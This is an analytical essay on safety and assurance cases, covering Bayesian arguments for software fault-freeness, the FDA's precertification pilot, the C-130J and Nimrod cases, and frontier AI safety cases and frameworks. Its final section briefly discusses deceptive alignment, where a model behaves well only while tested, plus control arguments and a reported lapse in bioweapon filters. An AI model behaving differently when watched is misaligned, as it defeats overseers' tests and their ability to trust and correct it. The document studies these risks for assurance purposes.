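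A target this strict is defensible. Across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, it still leaves a probability of about one in ten that a given system will fail catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has several such systems.

Fixing each fault as it appears improves reliability less and less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that show up most often are removed first, so the remaining ones take longer to find and removing them improves reliability less.

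A developer's track record isn't enough to support a claim about the system either. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its previous projects. For someone who starts with no opinion, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%, and it would take 98 out of 98 to reach 99%. The formula also assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones, and no measure of similarity exists. It is unclear, for instance, whether experience with automatic landing systems should count towards a system that controls the whole flight.

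Combining a good record with a long test gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini expected no dramatic improvement. They found that getting strong assurance from a short test requires strong beliefs before the test begins. Claims about process can supply such beliefs, if there are good grounds for them.

### Process evidence as a starting belief

It is hard to derive a failure rate from the fact that a team held design reviews. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) suggests using process evidence to support a different claim, that the system has no faults that could breach its safety requirements. Reviews and proofs are meant to make the software correct, and with simple software they sometimes succeed. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) describes the probability of such perfection as a bridge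 between correctness, the goal of software verification, and reliability, which matters for the whole system.

The advantage is that a perfect system never fails, however long people use it. Suppose people will use a system 10,000 times in its lifetime. To be 90% sure that it will never fail in that time, an engineer would have to show that it fails at most about once in 100,000 uses. A 90% probability that the system is perfect gives the same assurance, and would still do so for a million uses.

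Tests can then raise this probability. Take a system that is one of two kinds. Either it never fails, or it fails on average once in 1,000 uses, independently each time. Let θ be the probability, based on the process evidence alone, that it is the kind that never fails. The system then passes n tests. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it is nevertheless the failing kind is

(1 − θ) × 0.999ⁿ / (θ + (1 − θ) × 0.999ⁿ).

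A system of the failing kind would pass 3,000 tests in a row with a probability of 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0497. If θ is 0.5, the remaining doubt is 0.5 × 0.0497 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.0497), which is about 4.7%. If θ is 0.9, the remaining doubt is about 0.55%. Better process evidence has reduced the doubt by a factor of more than eight with the same tests. An engineer who started with θ at 0.5 would need about 2,200 more successful tests to reduce the doubt to 0.55%.

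This gives process claims a larger role than Habli and colleagues give them. Process claims still justify trust in the test results, but they also determine how strongly the engineer believes the claim about the system before seeing any results.

### When the tests might pass anything

The calculation so far assumes that the tests work as intended. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance that the organisation's tests pass whatever the system does. For example, a faulty script might compare the system's output with a copy of that output, or the people who labelled the test images might have copied the model's answers. Assume for now that the chance is the same for both kinds of system.

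A system of the failing kind can now pass in two ways. The tests may be unable to detect its failures, with a probability of 0.05, or they may work but happen to find none, with a probability of 0.95 × 0.0497. The total probability of passing is about 0.097. With θ at 0.5, the doubt after 3,000 tests is 0.097 / 1.097, or about 8.9%.

More tests help only a little, because they shrink the second term towards zero but leave the first unchanged. The doubt therefore never falls below 0.05 / 1.05, or about 4.8%. The table shows the results for three values of θ.

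| Starting probability θ that the system never fails | Doubt after 3,000 tests that certainly work | Doubt after 3,000 tests with a 5% chance of being blind | Limit that the doubt in the previous column approaches with more tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31% | 47% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 8.9% | 4.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.55% | 1.1% | 0.55% |

The second and fourth columns are almost identical because a million tests with a 5% chance of being blind provide no more evidence than about 3,000 tests that certainly work. Bishop and colleagues proved that if the judge of the tests is perfect, enough successes will bring anyone close to certainty that a system is free of faults, as long as the initial probability they gave this wasn't zero. That guarantee no longer holds if there is even a small doubt about the judge.

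A single organisational claim, that the testers would notice a failure, can therefore limit the value of all the test evidence. If the claim is doubtful, the organisation should check the tests before paying to run more of them. It could plant known faults in a copy of the system and see whether the tests detect them. This would rule out tests that pass everything, though not tests that miss a particular kind of fault. It could also hire a second test team. If each team's tests had a 5% chance of being blind, independently of the other's, the lowest possible doubt with θ at 0.5 would fall from 4.8% to about 0.25%. The gain would be much smaller if both teams relied on the same mistaken requirements.

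The assumption that blind tests are equally likely for both kinds of system is probably too generous. An organisation careless enough to build a faulty system is also more likely to test it badly. Suppose the overall chance of blind tests is still 5%, but they occur only with failing systems. With θ at 0.5, one failing system in ten then has blind tests. The doubt after 3,000 tests rises to about 12.6%, and more tests can never bring it below 9.1%.

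### Can anyone know the starting probability?

In practice, nobody can get a value for θ directly from training records and review minutes. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two ways to estimate it. An organisation might point to similar products that it built in the same way and that turned out to be fault-free. Or it might combine an estimate of how many faults there usually are before verification with the share that verification usually catches. Both methods require knowing that some past product had no faults left, but people know at most that it ran for a long time without trouble.

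Expert judgement is a doubtful substitute. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people estimate probabilities well when they get quick feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. But an expert on safety-critical software sees few products and seldom learns their true failure rates. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposes testing the approach by experiment. It notes that nobody can evaluate standards for such software by counting failures, since good software is not expected to have any.

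The licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s shows how hard it is to agree on such judgements. Bishop and colleagues recount that the reactor's emergency shutdown software was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence about its development, testing and analysis supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a stronger claim could be made for a simpler backup system. The regulators accepted the weaker figure on qualitative evidence, such as the quality of the production process and an extensive analysis of the code. Extensive statistical testing after licensing also supported it. The judgement relied partly on process and turned out well, but the target was modest enough to test. It was never clear how confident the regulators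 had been or needed to be.

Conservative bounds partly address the problem. The worked example used an arbitrary failure rate of one in 1,000 uses. Strigini and Povyakalo show that an assessor who knows only θ can instead find the failure rate that gives the most pessimistic prediction. A system that fails very often would almost certainly have failed a test already, and one that fails extremely rarely does little harm, so the worst case lies in between. With θ at 0.5 and 3,000 successful tests, the worst case is a system that fails about once in 2,300 uses. The probability that the next use fails is then about 1 in 11,000, and no other failure rate makes it higher. The arbitrary rate in the worked example gave about 1 in 21,000, roughly half the worst-case probability.

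The same method gives useful forecasts for long-lived products. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a safety-critical system in a car model whose whole fleet has gone a year without a failure of that system. The worst-case probability of another year without a failure is above 80% if θ was 0.5, and above 95% if θ was 0.9. As the forecast period gets longer, the worst-case probability falls towards θ.

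Some assessors will not want to put any probability on a system being perfect. Bishop and colleagues show that this limits how low a failure probability they can claim. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 2,000 uses and says nothing more. Before any tests, the worst case is a 1% chance that the system always fails, so the expert can claim only that the next use will fail with a probability of at most about 1 in 95. After 50 successful uses, this figure falls to about 1 in 1,700. It can never fall below 1 in 2,000, whereas an expert who allows some chance of perfection can go on to claim lower figures.

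These bounds protect an assessor who doesn't know how bad a faulty system would be. They don't protect against an inflated θ or tests that can't detect the faults, and an organisation has an obvious interest in a high θ. A sceptical assessor can instead run the calculation backwards. In the worked example, reducing the doubt to 1% with 3,000 tests requires a θ of about 0.83. The assessor can then ask whether the process evidence makes it five times as likely as not that the developers got everything right. That question is still hard to answer, but people can debate it openly.

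### Systems that always make some mistakes

A trained model is almost never free of faults. A perfect X-ray model would find every collapsed lung, but the hospital accepts in advance that version 3.1 may miss one in twenty. Strigini and Povyakalo count only faults that could breach a safety requirement, and they also allow "quasi-fault-freeness", in which a system fails extremely rarely instead of never. Neither helps much with a model that makes a relevant mistake every few dozen images. A single failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero, and any realistic test of the model would produce one early.

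The reasoning still works if both kinds of model are imperfect. Suppose a model from a sound process misses 3% of collapsed lungs, and one from a poor process misses 8%. Version 3.1 passes if it misses at most 20 of the 400 collapsed lungs in the hospital's archive. The better kind of model would pass about 99% of the time, and the worse kind about 1.3% of the time. If the hospital thought both equally likely beforehand, a pass reduces the probability that version 3.1 is the worse kind from 50% to about 1.3%.

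For a target this modest, the test provides most of the support, so the hospital needs no strong beliefs about the developer's process. It does need to trust the test, though. A 5% chance that the labels were so poor that any model would have passed raises the doubt from 1.3% to about 6%. For learned models with ordinary error rates, Habli and colleagues are therefore right to treat process claims mainly as backing for the evidence.

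A high probability of perfection is more plausible for the simple software around the model. The rule that leaves children's images in order of arrival might be twenty lines long, and two people could check it completely in an afternoon. If much of the system's safety depends on such rules, the hospital can use the original calculation for them and the modified one for the model.

### Tests under other conditions

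A test set may contain a different mix of inputs from the one the system receives in use. This matters less for claims of perfection, because software that responds correctly to every possible input does so however often each input occurs. Strigini and Povyakalo count this as a major advantage, since a supplier's claim of fault-freeness still holds for a new customer if the range of inputs and the correct responses to them stay the same. A measured failure rate may change when the mix of inputs changes, as the hospital's images from portable machines showed.

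For measured rates, Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to account for doubt about whether the test conditions match real use. The assessor estimates the probability that they match, and assumes that the system will fail whenever they do not. An assessor who is 98% sure of the match has to add up to two percentage points to the probability of failure. That is far too much for an airliner system that may fail only once in a billion hours. The hospital might be able to accept it, but would do better to reduce the doubt by drawing its test images from last month's queue.

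## Do well-run organisations and sound processes produce safer systems?

A hospital that trusts an X-ray model more because its developer follows a sound process assumes that companies with better processes tend to build safer products. In principle, somebody could test this by rating many companies' processes and comparing the ratings with the measured safety of their products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, took some steps towards such a comparison between 2017 and 2022.

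### The FDA's precertification pilot

The FDA reviews many medical devices one at a time before sale. This works poorly for software, because developers keep changing it. In July 2017 the agency launched a pilot to test whether it could appraise a company's "culture of quality and organizational excellence" and then ask for less information about each of its products. The plan had four parts: an appraisal of the company, a decision on whether a given product needed review before sale, a streamlined review if it did, and monitoring of the product in use.

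More than 100 companies expressed interest in the FDA's pilot, and the agency chose Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. They ranged from start-ups to multinationals, but the selection criteria included a demonstrated record of quality. The pilot therefore had few, if any, badly run companies to compare with the well-run ones.

Teams that included software, clinical and compliance experts spent three to four days on each appraisal (FDA mid-year update, 2019). Later appraisals relied more on remote work. The appraisers organised their questions around five principles, set out in the agency's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022).

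| Excellence principle | What the appraisers wanted to learn |
|---|---|
| Product quality | How the company measures quality and deals with defects that affect safety |
| Cybersecurity responsibility | How it finds threats, tells people about them and counters them |
| Patient safety | Whether it has established processes for managing risk and protecting data |
| Proactive culture | Whether its programmes go beyond basic training in procedures |
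| Clinical responsibility | What part clinical staff play |

The agency collected more than 250 overlapping indicators from the appraisals, a public workshop, comments and the literature. It sorted them into nine categories: complaints, data quality, defects, device activations and user adherence, regression testing (checks that a change has not broken something else), releases, rollbacks, services and security.

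Some of these indicators would be useful evidence in an assurance case. One is the share of product issues that the company had already identified when they occurred, which is close to the share of incidents that had a cause in the hazard log. Others are hard to interpret. For example, the FDA wants companies to seek feedback from users, and a company that does so will probably have a higher complaint rate, measured as complaints per unit sold. The published list gives formulas without acceptable ranges, so a reader cannot tell what a good score would be.

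The FDA found data on whether a process was effective more informative than written procedures alone. It also saw that some companies could show staff followed documented processes, while more mature ones could point to specific occasions when an indicator had led them to improve a process or device.

### How the appraisals compared with ordinary review

In the first test, FDA staff gave experienced reviewers shortened applications for products the agency had already reviewed, along with a summary of a company appraisal, and asked whether this was enough for a decision. The reviewers generally said it was. But the summary was a mock-up that staff had put together from site visits to the pilot companies and public comments. The test measured whether reviewers felt able to decide, so it could not have shown that companies with good appraisals make safer devices.

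The final report was less encouraging about the summaries. It found that reviewers could use either a bare statement that the company was precertified or a detailed report to study alongside the device. Summaries with an intermediate level of detail "prompted more questions than they answered". *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* (Lenz, 2022) points out that writing the detailed report might be as much work as writing the documents it was meant to replace.

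In the second test, the FDA put new applications through both the ordinary and the streamlined procedure. In *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020), it reported that reviewers needed the documents connecting a product's intended use to its clinical evaluation and performance, and that information about the company's development process added context. However, the software information reviewers needed to reach the same outcome as an ordinary review varied, and the agency was still investigating why. In the final report, the FDA didn't say how many products went through both procedures or how often the decisions agreed.

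The agency also had trouble with the monitoring part of the plan. Companies had many measures of usability and product performance, but measures of benefit to patients' health were harder to find.

The FDA concluded that an appraisal could not replace reviews of each device's clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Such reviews were especially valuable for novel and higher-risk devices. Even for low-risk devices, the agency wanted further work before it would name any that could rely on an appraisal alone. It did find that information about a company's development process could apply to several devices, much as the NCSC lets a vendor reuse evidence about its general practices.

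### The legal obstacle and the missing evidence

The FDA stopped its precertification pilot because it lacked the legal power to continue. Congress had never authorised precertification, so the agency had to use an existing route called De Novo classification, which few of the participants' products could take. Each decision under that route would also have created requirements for all later devices of the same kind, including those from companies outside the pilot. The FDA could not compel participants to provide extra information. The law also limited the number of participants, because a federal agency needs special approval to ask ten or more organisations identical questions. In September 2022 the agency called its approach "not practical to implement" under existing law.

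The FDA started from the premise that the rigorous use of appropriate processes leads to safe and effective software, but its precertification pilot produced no result showing that the devices of highly rated companies harm fewer patients. The nine companies in the pilot were too few and had a narrow range of eligible products, and the agency struggled to make their information comparable. It had also chosen not to fix its criteria in advance, which left the early appraisals too vague to support regulatory decisions. Some of these weaknesses came from the law, but a new law authorising precertification would not by itself supply the missing evidence.

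Supporters had argued mainly from the nature of software. Scott Gottlieb, the FDA's commissioner in 2017, wanted regulation suited to products that change repeatedly, and Bakul Patel, who worked on digital health at the agency, expected beneficial software to reach patients sooner. The lawyer Bradley Merrill Thompson was the most persistent critic. Al-Faruque (2022), in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, recounts that Thompson had warned for years that the FDA lacked the legal authority for the programme. Start-ups would also be at a disadvantage because they have little history to appraise. Thompson still thought something like the programme was necessary.

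Lenz suggests that the pilot may have confirmed the case for reviewing moderate-risk devices before sale, even when the maker has passed an appraisal that goes beyond the normal manufacturing rules. Jones (2022), in *The FAA Software Precertification Pilot Program*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, complained that the final report contained none of the "key findings" mentioned in its title. This is too harsh, because the FDA did reach a conclusion about reviewing individual devices, but the report did lack results that anyone could check.

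### Counting faults in the C-130J's code

Conventional software allows a more direct comparison, because analysts can count the faults in the code. In the 1990s the UK Ministry of Defence was about to take delivery of the C-130J, a military transport aircraft with many safety-critical software systems. The Ministry had outside engineers assess these systems by static analysis, which means examining code without running it (Granville and Harrison, 1998).

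German (2003), in *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned*, compared software from the two strictest levels of DO-178B, the aviation standard at the time, and found no discernible difference in the rate of anomalies between Level A and Level B. Level A mainly adds a demanding form of testing, in which developers show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) took the result to suggest that this testing does little to reveal the serious defects that remain.

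To save money, the analysts compared only Levels A and B of DO-178B, which differ little in their number of objectives. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) lists 66 objectives at Level A, 65 at Level B and 28 at Level D. Comparing Level A with Level D would have been a much better test of whether rigour matters.

The timing of the analysis is a worse problem. Daniels (2019), in *Thorough Test Suite?*, calls the inference flawed because schedule pressure meant the analysts received most of the code before it had been through full DO-178B verification. Tests that had not yet been run could not have removed any faults, so German would have found no difference between the levels however effective the extra testing was.

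Daniels was writing from memory more than 20 years later, but had led one of the teams that did the work. This account fits another of German's findings, that the analysts found surprising amounts of "dead" code, which can never run, at both levels. Rushby notes that the extra testing at Level A exposes such code, so one would expect developers who had finished that testing to have dealt with most of the dead code.

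"Anomaly" is also a broad term. In an earlier post in *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, Daniels (2014) recalls about seven categories, from faults that affected the safety of flight to spelling mistakes in the documents. German puts the share with safety implications at about 1%, whereas the National Research Council, citing an earlier paper, writes of many serious safety-related defects. They could both be right, because at German's average rate for the programming language Ada, 25 anomalies per thousand lines, a program of 100,000 lines would have 2,500 anomalies, and about 25 of them would have safety implications.

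German found larger differences between languages. C programs averaged 26 to 167 anomalies per thousand lines, while programs in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for critical software, averaged 4. But Daniels recalls only one SPARK program on the aircraft. Its developers had an unusually precise specification and help from a specialist firm, so the low rate may be due as much to the specification and the people as to the language.

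The differences between suppliers are probably the most interesting result for claims about organisations. The best C program had a lower anomaly rate than the average Ada program. The worst had 500 anomalies per thousand lines, and Daniels, who analysed it, found that the code did not match the design and the design did not match the requirements. Lockheed, the aircraft's manufacturer, dropped that supplier. This looks like bad software from a badly run organisation, but the judgement about the organisation is inferred from the code, because nobody had rated the suppliers' practices beforehand.

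### Certificates, track records and recalls

The National Research Council found that products with a Common Criteria security certificate had no fewer vulnerabilities than products without one, and sometimes more. It gives the example of Microsoft's Windows 2000, which went through an evaluation that cost many millions of dollars. The developers of Windows Server 2003 instead analysed likely threats and ran static analysis tools during development. Even before it was evaluated, Windows Server 2003 had about half as many critical vulnerabilities in the field as Windows 2000.

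The example suggests that finding faults in the code is worth more than an evaluation that concentrates on documents and security features. But the comparison wasn't controlled, since the two products were different versions from different years. A member of the council's committee had also taken part in the work at Microsoft.

Defenders of process standards like to cite aviation's safety record. Flight-control software had a central role in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, so Rushby's statement that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to software error is out of date. The overall record remains very good, but it is hard to know how much of this is due to the process standard DO-178B. Rushby lists other possible reasons: the industry has few companies, most of them with long experience and a culture of safety; its products are similar and change slowly; and investigators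 study every accident. There is also no comparable group of airliners whose makers did not use the standard, because it became the norm worldwide.

Recall data at least indicate where processes fail. The National Research Council cites an FDA study of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998, of which faulty software caused 242. In 192 of those (79%), developers had introduced the defect while changing existing software. The study did not compare companies that control changes well with those that control them badly, but it gives a hospital good reason to ask how a developer checks updates to a model, as well as how it built the model.

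### The Nimrod: a safety case from organisations that failed

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, attributes the fire to fuel leaking onto hot pipes in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

The manufacturer BAE Systems and a project team at the Ministry of Defence drew up the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It cost more than £400,000. The inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, London Review of Books). Anyone who relied on the safety case was also relying on several claims about these organisations that the inquiry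 found to be false.

| Claim about the organisations | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|
| Competent engineers had examined each hazard with care | BAE Systems rushed the work and left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the one that involved the hot pipes |
| The manufacturer told its customer what remained to be done | At meetings in 2004 it gave the misleading impression that the task was complete |
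| The ministry put airworthiness first | Its priorities had moved towards financial targets, among them a 20% cut in output costs within five years |

The first two findings come from the executive summary, as reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, and the third comes from *The Nimrod Review* itself. The inquiry also blamed QinetiQ, the independent adviser meant to act as a check on the others.

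Most of these failings could not show up in the document, because a hazard log lists dangers in the aircraft and does not record whether an analyst was hurried or the ministry distracted. The ministry had other sources for some of this information, including a review team that warned it in 1998 about low staffing and declining experience among those who operated the Nimrod. The analysis did include the status of the unfinished hazards, so a reader who counted the entries would have found that it was incomplete.

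According to the inquiry, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* notes that design flaws from 1969, 1979 and 1989 all played a crucial part in the loss. The 30-year record was therefore less relevant than it seemed, because aircraft with all three flaws had been flying for at most about 12 years when work on the safety case began in 2001.

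Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. BAE Systems responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. If so, nobody can be certain that a better safety case would have saved the aircraft, but leaving hazards unexamined was a failure whatever started the fire. The Nimrod accident shows that a safety case can exist even when the organisations involved are failing. Because inquiries follow accidents, however, we cannot tell from this one how many equally poor safety cases belong to systems that have never had an accident.

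### What carries over to machine learning

The results about code carry over least to machine-learning models. An X-ray model's behaviour depends mainly on millions of learned numbers. The program that uses them is mostly arithmetic with few decisions, so a handful of images could satisfy the test requirement for Level A without showing how often the model misses a collapsed lung. The results are still relevant to the ordinary software around the model, such as the rule that keeps children's images out of the ranking.

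The FDA's conclusion about clinical performance probably applies more strongly to learned models. Two models from the same careful team can perform very differently if one team member found better training images, or if one hospital uses more portable machines. But few of Rushby's explanations for aviation's good record apply to learned models. Their developers may release several versions a year, and many of the companies are young.

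The Nimrod's lessons need the least adaptation to machine learning, because they concern people and paperwork. For example, a hospital that receives a safety case for an X-ray model can count the unresolved hazards itself before reading the summary, and ask which of the system's years of good service came before the latest change.

None of these studies rated developers of learned models and then measured how safe their models were. For X-ray models, such a study might recruit several dozen developers and have appraisers rate each one's practices before anyone knew the test results. An independent laboratory would test all the models on the same unpublished images from several hospitals. Radiologists would then check a random sample of images from actual use for cases the models had missed.

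A study's ability to detect a difference in miss rates between well-rated and poorly rated developers depends on how many developers it includes. If miss rates vary between developers with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, the study would need about 36 developers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. With nine developers in total, as in the FDA's pilot, the difference would have to be about six points to have the same chance of being detected.

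Even a large study of this kind would have trouble separating the effects of good practice from those of money, since a rich company can afford both careful reviews and more training images. An experiment could separate them by giving 72 teams the same images, computing power and deadline, and randomly choosing half of them to work with an independent verification team. If those teams' models missed fewer collapsed lungs on new images, the verification would be the likely reason. However, the experiment would test only one practice at a time, and researchers cannot randomly assign a culture of safety to a team.

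## What do developers of the most capable AI models claim about their organisations, and who checks?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the other developers of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones, have to argue that the harms that worry them most, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon, will not happen even once. They have no count of failures to rely on, whereas a hospital can count the collapsed lungs that an X-ray model misses.

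Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, adapted the safety case to this problem. Their top claim is that a set of AI systems is unlikely to cause a catastrophe if the developer deploys it in a particular setting for a fixed period. "Unlikely" might mean a probability below 0.1%. The developer lists the outcomes it must prevent, justifies its assumptions about the setting, and then uses one or more of four arguments:

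- Inability: the systems could not cause the outcome even without restrictions.
- Control: they could not cause it under the restrictions in place.
- Trustworthiness: they could cause it, but they reliably behave as their developers intend.
- Deference: AI advisers that are at least as credible as human experts judge the systems to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models become more powerful.

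All four are system claims, but they depend on claims about people. In an inability argument, a red team (specialists who look for ways to cause harm) lists the strategies that users or the model might try, turns them into practice tasks, and shows that the model fails at them even after extra training. The conclusion follows only if the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the users will be, and Clymer and colleagues admit that this could be difficult to justify. This is an organisational claim about competence, and it needs its own evidence, such as the team's record of finding weaknesses that others had missed.

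Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, likewise concentrate on whether a system is "safe enough to deploy in a given way". They think developers can already write rudimentary cases from their existing safety policies, but that cases for future systems will probably require research breakthroughs. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) then published a template for an inability argument, which it calls a proof of concept. A full case for a current system would also have to argue, for example, that the developer has an appropriate safety culture and staff with the right training.

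### Does the argument start too late?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that these proposals concentrate on the finished model and treat a system as safe because the developer cannot find anything wrong with it at deployment. They contrast this with aviation, where aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the aircraft don't crash in tests.

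In their own example, the top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The level below covers two dangers. The model might help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, or it might show "deceptive alignment", in which it only appears to share its developers' aims. For each danger, the developer has to argue separately about development, deployment and the period after deployment. The argument about weapons might start from the fact that nobody can remove all the relevant material from the training data. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and documents the remaining risk. A named "risk owner" then accepts this risk or pays for more work.

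The objection is most persuasive for deceptive alignment. If a model might behave well only while somebody is testing it, good test results are weak evidence, and how the developer trained it matters more. But the comparison with aviation is too generous to AI developers. Aircraft engineers know a great deal about which decisions make a wing strong, and nobody has comparable knowledge of which training decisions make a frontier model safe. A developer could therefore document many careful decisions without showing that any of them made the model safer.

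Feakins and colleagues also slightly understate the scope of the earlier proposals. Clymer and colleagues count use inside the company as deployment, and they want auditors to keep checking a case and to revoke approval if it no longer holds. They say that developers could adapt the framework to decisions about training. Feakins and colleagues reply that this still separates stages that belong in one argument.

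Feakins and colleagues read *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) as implying that arguments about organisational and training culture matter only for "low-capability systems". They think the opposite is more plausible, because a dangerous and opaque model depends more on the organisation around it.

Hilton and colleagues' own summaries contain no such restriction. Their abstract presents safety cases as a way to demonstrate safety to decision-makers and to support the commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post about the paper, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe a safety case that evolves throughout development and that engineers might consult when deciding whether to train a model to refuse certain requests. The post does separate the two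 levels, putting organisation-wide policies in the company's safety framework and analysis of a particular system in the safety case.

It is reasonable to treat weaker models differently, because if a mistake can do little harm, a competent and careful team may be almost all the assurance anyone needs. An assurance case for a stronger model needs much more, but it should still cover the team.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), from researchers at York, makes the safety case for a model part of a larger case about the people and institutions that use it. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The argument weighs safety alongside issues such as privacy and fairness, combines social and technical evidence, and follows established safety practice. In one of its examples, an organisation formally has human oversight of an AI system, but the oversight cannot work because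 staff do not feel safe to disagree with the system's decisions.

At least one developer argues from development as well as from tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight main claims about misalignment, which occurs when a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Its four sub-claims rest on experience with Anthropic's earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models, and an assessment of those models. Only the last sub-claim is mainly about the finished product. Another main claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", serves as the side-claim that Anthropic has thought of the important ways things could go wrong.

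### What the law makes companies state

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks". A provider can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, completed in July 2025. The code's chapter on safety and security requires signatories to write a safety framework and give it to the European Commission's AI Office.

One commitment in the chapter is almost entirely about the organisation. Signatories must define who oversees the risks, who owns them, who monitors them and who provides assurance about them. They must give these people enough resources and promote a healthy risk culture. The chapter lists signs of such a culture: staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, people use the internal reporting channels, managers act on the reports, and the company does not retaliate against workers who take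 information about systemic risks to the authorities. Most of these signs concern whether the channels work, but the company runs the surveys itself.

The duties on providers have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission could enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026.

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. The framework must also cover the governance practices meant to ensure the developer follows it. A developer that breaches its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. However, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

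Such a law makes a company's statements about itself more credible, because a false one can be expensive. It also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the statements vague. For example, a promise to "consider" an external audit every year is much harder to break than a promise to have one.

### How much do the published frameworks promise?

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the organisation SaferAI, scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after the Seoul summit. They derived their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it met to the highest standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we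 may consider".

Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 54%.

For governance alone, that figure would have been 75%, while the median was 20%. This is the widest gap in the study, and it suggests that companies could write much stronger commitments about their own organisation without inventing anything. The table shows some of the results on governance, culture and outside checks.

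| What the framework should provide | Highest score | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| An executive responsible for risk | Anthropic, 75% | Eight companies scored 0% |
| A management committee for risk | G42, 90% | Nine scored 0% |
| Internal audit of risk management | Microsoft, 50% | Seven scored 0% |
| External audit | G42, 90% | Anthropic scored 75% and OpenAI 50% |
| A culture of attention to risk | NVIDIA, 75% | Eight scored 10% or less |
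| Ways for staff to speak up | Anthropic and G42, 90% | OpenAI scored 25% |
| Freedom for outside evaluators to report their findings | 0% | All twelve scored 0% |

Anthropic scored 90% for speaking up because it made several specific promises. Staff could anonymously report breaches of the framework to the executive in charge of it, and reports about that executive would go to the board. The company would protect people who reported breaches from retaliation, and it would not use contracts to stop current or former employees from publicly criticising its safety. OpenAI's framework mentioned a whistleblowing policy but included no promise to refrain from retaliation.

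All of these scores measure what companies wrote. Stelling and colleagues say the scores might underrate a company with good practices and few documents, or overrate one that doesn't keep its promises. They give the example of xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a report on its evaluations even though it had promised in its framework to share the results. The scores also don't measure whether a process is effective. Anthropic's commitment to an external review about once a year was among the strongest, but the review covered only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the procedures reduced risk.

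Some of the rankings depend on judgement, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them. The results are partly out of date, because in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that they assessed.

A later disclosure by Anthropic shows how much a safeguard in use can differ from its written description. In May 2025, the company deployed filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on conversations with contractors until April 2026. During those eleven months, readers of the company's published commitments could not have known about this gap. The public learned of it because Anthropic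 included it in the August risk report.

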